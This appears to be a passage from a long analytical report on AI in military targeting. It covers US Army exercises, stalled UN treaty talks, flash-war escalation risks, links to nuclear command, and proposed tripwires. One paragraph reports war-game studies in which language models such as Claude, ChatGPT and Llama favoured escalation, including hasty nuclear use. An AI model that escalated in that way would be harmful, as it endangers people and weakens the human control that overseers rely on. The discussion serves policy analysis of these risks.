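This is weaker than Coffman's promise. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. It classes a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input, even if an operator can override it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if software finds and prioritises possible targets but an operator selects the ones to attack. The Yuma engagement fits the semi-autonomous description well.

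"Appropriate" also leaves room for judgment by the people applying it. Campaigners ask whether the approver had enough information, time and authority. A commander could argue that 20 seconds is appropriate for an enemy launcher about to fire, and the quoted wording alone would not rule that out.

### Why a ban on a type of weapon could miss the problem

Two artillery units could use identical targeting software in different ways. In one, the gun fires as soon as the software finds a target. In the other, it fires when an officer clicks "accept", which the officer always does within two seconds. A treaty banning weapons that select and engage targets without further human action would cover the first unit but not the second. A software change could turn the second into the first, perhaps overnight.

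This is why Nolan says the campaign wants meaningful human control to be a general obligation on any use of force, "rather than seeking to regulate any specific technology". Such a duty would apply to both units and to Project Convergence, whatever the Army called its software.

The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, has made narrower demands as well. Its *The story so far* describes calls to prohibit autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control and those that target people. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not have affected the engagement at Yuma, where the targets were mock-up vehicles and air-defence weapons. The other ban might not have either, since the system was not an autonomous weapon.

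A general duty would be harder to enforce. An inspector can test whether a gun will fire without a click. To judge whether the officer had enough time and information, the inspector would need logs of real strikes, which few armies would hand over. Governments also disagree about what human control requires. Heller notes that 70 states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, acknowledged this disagreement in a joint UN statement in 2022.

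### Two more years of talks

The main forum for a treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN agreement with 128 member states that has separate protocols for particular weapons. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty.

States met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on them to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, but negotiations had not begun. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting them. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

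*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened during the final night. At about two in the morning, the draft still included wording that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his account of the closed session relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. He blames the United States for helping to weaken earlier drafts, but says Russia held out at the end.

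ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that states agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. In The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), the conference chair, Julien Thöni, presented the outcome as an agreement to start drafting. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

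Support is much broader in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The resolutions received 164 votes in favour in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* appears to report the 2026 result. These resolutions are not legally binding, and campaigners complained that a few heavily armed states had weakened the 2024 text to keep formal treaty work inside the CCW.

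Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to negotiate it outside the CCW. That would avoid the Russian and American vetoes, but the treaty would not bind the US Army unless the United States joined. The CCW instrument may not cover systems like FIRESTORM or NGC2 either. It concerns lethal autonomous weapons, and its content is still undecided. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, included "AI in the targeting cycle" when she criticised the delay, which suggests that the campaign will press for wider coverage. Without wider coverage, an army could comply with the new rules by having a person approve strikes.

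## Could targeting at this speed make a war escalate?

Nolan's objections would apply even if only one army had a system like FIRESTORM, but Klare worries about two nuclear powers each having one. He begins his argument with Project Convergence, and he fears that a conventional war could turn nuclear before anyone had time to stop it.

In his July 2023 essay, Klare makes four claims that build on one another:

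1. Project Convergence tests parts of JADC2, the network that is meant to connect all US forces.
2. The Pentagon will eventually connect JADC2 to nuclear command, the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry the president's orders to launch.
3. Russia and China are building similar networks.
4. All of these networks will make errors, and they will react to one another's errors faster than people can intervene.

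He imagines a clash between the United States and China near Taiwan or in the South China Sea. JADC2 orders heavy bombing of bases and command systems in China, China hits US facilities in return, and JADC2 makes a "lightning decision" to retaliate with tactical nuclear weapons.

The first claim is sound, and by 2024 the connections reached well beyond the Army. Coffman told reporters at Capstone 4 that Army sensors had sent data to weapons in every service, and that the other services' sensors had done the same.

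The third claim is plausible, but Klare concedes that little is publicly known about the Russian and Chinese systems. His evidence is a command centre that Russia opened in Moscow in 2014 and a Pentagon report on a Chinese concept called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare. Most of the dispute is about the other two claims.

### Errors that feed each other

Klare takes the idea behind his fourth claim from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre compares a possible "flash war" to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by about a tenth within minutes. Sales by one automated trading program pushed prices down, other programs responded by selling, and their sales pushed prices down further.

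In a flash war, one country's software would mistake some movement for the start of an attack and order preparations to strike back. The other country's software would detect those preparations and order its own.

A hypothetical example separates the effect of speed from the other causes of escalation. Suppose each side's response is 20 per cent stronger than the move it answers. After ten responses, the violence is about six times what it was at the start. If each response is instead 20 per cent weaker, the violence falls to about a tenth and the crisis dies out. In both cases, speed changes only how long the ten responses take. If they take ten minutes rather than ten hours, a president may not have time to telephone the other side.

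On this view, faster targeting is dangerous when something else is already making the responses more severe, such as a misread signal or a policy of always hitting back harder. Klare gives a possible example of such a policy in his report for the Arms Control Association, where he writes that US, Russian and Chinese military doctrine all favour fast, heavy attacks at the very start of a war.

The comparison with the stock market is weakest on human approval, because the trading programs bought and sold without it, whereas the chain at Yuma stopped until a commander approved the strike. A flash war would require armies to drop that approval or make it so routine that it no longer interrupted the chain. Software could still cause a milder escalation before anyone fired, for example by sending more drones towards a border or recommending a higher state of alert.

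Klare's essay makes the comparison look closer than it is by saying that computers "issued fire instructions" at Yuma without mentioning the commander's approval. The phrase could be literally true if it refers to the data the system sent to the gun after that approval. But someone who reads only the essay would probably conclude that no person was involved.

Klare has a better example in his Arms Control Association report, from a September 2020 test of the Air Force's part of JADC2. AI interpreted the sensor data, selected a response and directed a howitzer to fire at a mock cruise missile. Will Roper, then the Air Force's acquisition chief, said machines communicating with each other could do this easily, but that it would be impossible for people. Klare does not say whether anyone approved the shot. Even if nobody did, shooting down an incoming missile gives an enemy less reason to escalate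 than hitting a command post on its territory.

### What Klare saw at Capstone 4

When Klare visited Camp Pendleton in March 2024, a floor screen showed a battle across the western Pacific. "Red" forces pushed deep into the territory of US allies, and "blue" forces drove them back and retook the islands they had seized. The Army called red a "near-peer adversary". Klare took this to mean China attacking an island state such as Taiwan or the Philippines, a reasonable reading given the geography.

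His hosts told him that the coalition had to find enemy ships, planes and missiles quickly and disable them before they did serious damage. If it was too slow, it could suffer heavy losses and face a long war with no sure winner.

Klare worried about the lack of discussion of AI errors because he thought such errors could endanger soldiers or provoke unintended escalation. He also asked in his article what assurance there was that neither side would use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat, and had received none from anyone at Project Convergence.

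The second point is rather unfair as a complaint about the Army. No officer at Camp Pendleton could promise what Beijing would do, and Klare does not report asking. But he is right that it is a gap in the plan as the Army presented it. Blue wins this battle by destroying red's forces quickly, and a nuclear power that is losing quickly could use nuclear weapons, which the losing side in the Second World War did not have. Much of the exercise was closed to the public, and the Army may have studied this problem there.

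### What would connect Yuma to nuclear weapons?

The evidence for Klare's second claim comes mainly from General John Hyten, who was vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and had earlier commanded US nuclear forces. In a 2020 interview, Hyten said nuclear command and JADC2 were "intertwined" and that each had to inform the other. Klare quotes these remarks in his 2023 essay and concludes that the link could give computers "significant control" over the use of nuclear weapons.

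Hyten also said that some parts of nuclear command would have to stay separate from JADC2 because of "the unique nature of the nuclear business". Klare includes this in the Arms Control Association report but not in the essay. The report also quotes Admiral Charles Richard, who held Hyten's old nuclear post in 2022, telling senators that the two systems had to overlap "to a great extent".

Neither man proposed letting software launch anything. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin came close in 2019, when they argued that the United States might need an AI system that could detect an attack and direct its nuclear forces using responses chosen in advance. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said he had read the proposal and answered, "No. We do not." He called nuclear use "the ultimate human decision", although he wanted AI almost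 everywhere else in the Pentagon.

Sharing data can still be risky when only people have the authority to fire nuclear weapons. In the same report, Klare describes how JADC2 could automatically pass data about conventional fighting into the nuclear warning system during a crisis. The data might make a nuclear attack look more likely and lead commanders to raise the alert level, which the other side could then notice. A misidentified launcher at the front could start this sequence.

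Klare's argument in the report is more careful than the one in the essay. He writes that no Pentagon plan resembles the computers that start nuclear wars in films, and that people may keep the final authority to launch. His concern is that machines will do most of the work of judging what the enemy is doing and narrowing down the possible responses. The public evidence supports this concern much better than it supports the claim that JADC2 would decide on nuclear retaliation by itself.

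Escalation could also happen without any link between JADC2 and nuclear command. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment uses "entanglement" to describe nuclear and conventional forces relying on the same warning and communications systems. Klare discusses entanglement in connection with cyberattacks, but it also matters for targeting. Suppose software correctly identifies an enemy radar and recommends a missile strike, and a commander approves. If the radar is also used to detect nuclear attacks, the enemy may think a nuclear strike is coming.

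In that case, the object is identified correctly, but the commander also needed to know what else it was for. A recommendation that lists only the target's type and priority would omit that information. The target at Yuma was only 40 kilometres from the gun, which limits the danger, but a network that lets any service's sensors direct any service's weapons could reach much further.

### Hallucinations and misidentified tanks

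Klare warned in 2023 that military computers might "hallucinate" an imminent attack and start a war. The word comes from language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which sometimes make things up. The target-recognition software at Yuma worked differently. According to Stars and Stripes, it learned what enemy weapons looked like through repeated exposure and gave a confidence level when it identified an object as, for example, a particular model of tank.

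Target-recognition software can label a truck as a tank, though it will not make up a report of an invasion. Developers can measure how often it mislabels trucks by showing it a large number of them. They cannot test software meant to predict a surprise nuclear attack this way, because there has never been one to learn from. Analysts at Scharre's think tank made this point in 2019. Good results on a test range are therefore weak evidence of how AI would perform in nuclear warning.

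Language models have since become part of the Pentagon's plans. Klare (2026), in *AI Goes to War*, reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for advanced models. It is unclear whether NGC2 uses a language model to recommend targets. Soldiers at Capstone 6 used AI applications in NGC2, but these could have been image recognition tools or chatbots. The model's purpose also matters, since one that summarises supply reports is much less likely to start a war than one that proposes strikes.

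Klare says that when researchers tested Claude, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama in war games, all of them tended to favour escalation, including the hasty use of nuclear weapons. He does not name the studies or say how many games the models played, how often they chose nuclear weapons or what human players did in the same position. The results he reports are a reason for caution, but he does not show how large the risk is.

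The war games also did not test targeting, since the models chose actions in a crisis, while FIRESTORM chose a weapon for a target that sensors had already found. A direct test of the flash-war argument would have to set two targeting networks against each other, and no published experiment seems to have done this.

The results are more relevant to Klare's latest concern. He expects the modernised nuclear command system to use AI to generate a list of possible responses to an attack, from limited strikes to full retaliation. If a language model biased towards escalation generated that list, the president might never see the more restrained options.

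### Could faster targeting prevent a war?

The Army argues for speed partly because it could deter an attack. A government that expects its tanks and launchers to be hit within minutes has less to gain from an invasion and may decide against it. Klare says little about this possibility, which is difficult to test because it requires knowing why a war did not happen.

The same speed can make a crisis less stable once both sides have it. If each side believes that whoever strikes first will destroy the other's launchers, each has a reason to fire early, even if it would rather not fight. The advice Klare heard at Camp Pendleton, to find the enemy's forces and disable them before they can do damage, would make as much sense to Chinese commanders. The effect on deterrence probably depends on how well each side can protect its weapons, because an army whose weapons are hidden or keep moving is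 under less pressure to fire first.

Supporters of AI in command systems also argue that it gives leaders more time. As Klare describes their case, officers receive more data than they can read, and hypersonic missiles may leave as little as five minutes to respond. AI could sort the data quickly and identify the few enemy moves that need a response, leaving leaders more of that time to think.

But checking the software takes time, as Amoroso and colleagues point out. If AI gives a warning two minutes sooner and confirming it takes three minutes, leaders lose a minute. If they skip the check, they gain two minutes but rely entirely on the machine.

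Klare's example of a useful check is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received an electronic warning of a US missile attack in September 1983. Petrov was unsure of the warning and waited before telling his superiors that he thought, correctly, that it was a computer error. Klare concludes that machines are not capable of such doubts. But software can report uncertainty, and a warning system that did so clearly might have made Petrov's job easier. The case is better evidence for giving the person on duty enough time to assess a warning and permission to disbelieve it.

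### Tripwires and talks

Most of the remedies Klare proposes come from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and which reported in 2021. The commission wanted the armed forces to adopt AI faster, but warned that unchecked use could cause unintended escalation.

One of its proposals was that countries agree on "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop a system from escalating in certain situations until a person intervened. Scharre suggests something similar, based on the circuit breakers that stock exchanges use to halt trading when prices move too far. A targeting network might, for example, block any strike near a suspected nuclear site until a senior officer had reviewed it.

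No authority can impose a circuit breaker on two rival armies the way a financial exchange can on its traders, so each army would have to install its own and trust that the other had done so. An enemy that knew what triggered the pause might also exploit it by parking ordinary launchers beside nuclear ones. Even so, an army could adopt a circuit breaker without waiting for a treaty, and a pause on one side might be enough to stop the escalation.

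Confidence-building measures are meant to make each side's behaviour easier for the other to interpret. Klare's report recommends them alongside official talks and unofficial meetings between experts. The commission wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Talks with Russia had begun by September 2021, when the two countries agreed to set up a working group on capabilities "with strategic effects". President Biden suspended the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

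The United States has made more progress with China. In November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader agreement between the two leaders that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

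Bessent described the agreement in three ways in the same interview. He first referred to "any military decisions", then said AI would not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later said no major operation would start without human involvement. The last two versions would allow an army to automate a single artillery strike.

China's account was less specific. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which does not mention military decisions. Trump told reporters that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described, and neither side has explained how it would work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of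 military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted.

In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) called a ban on autonomy in major military actions "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation. The Army's 2020 system would have complied with such a ban without changes.
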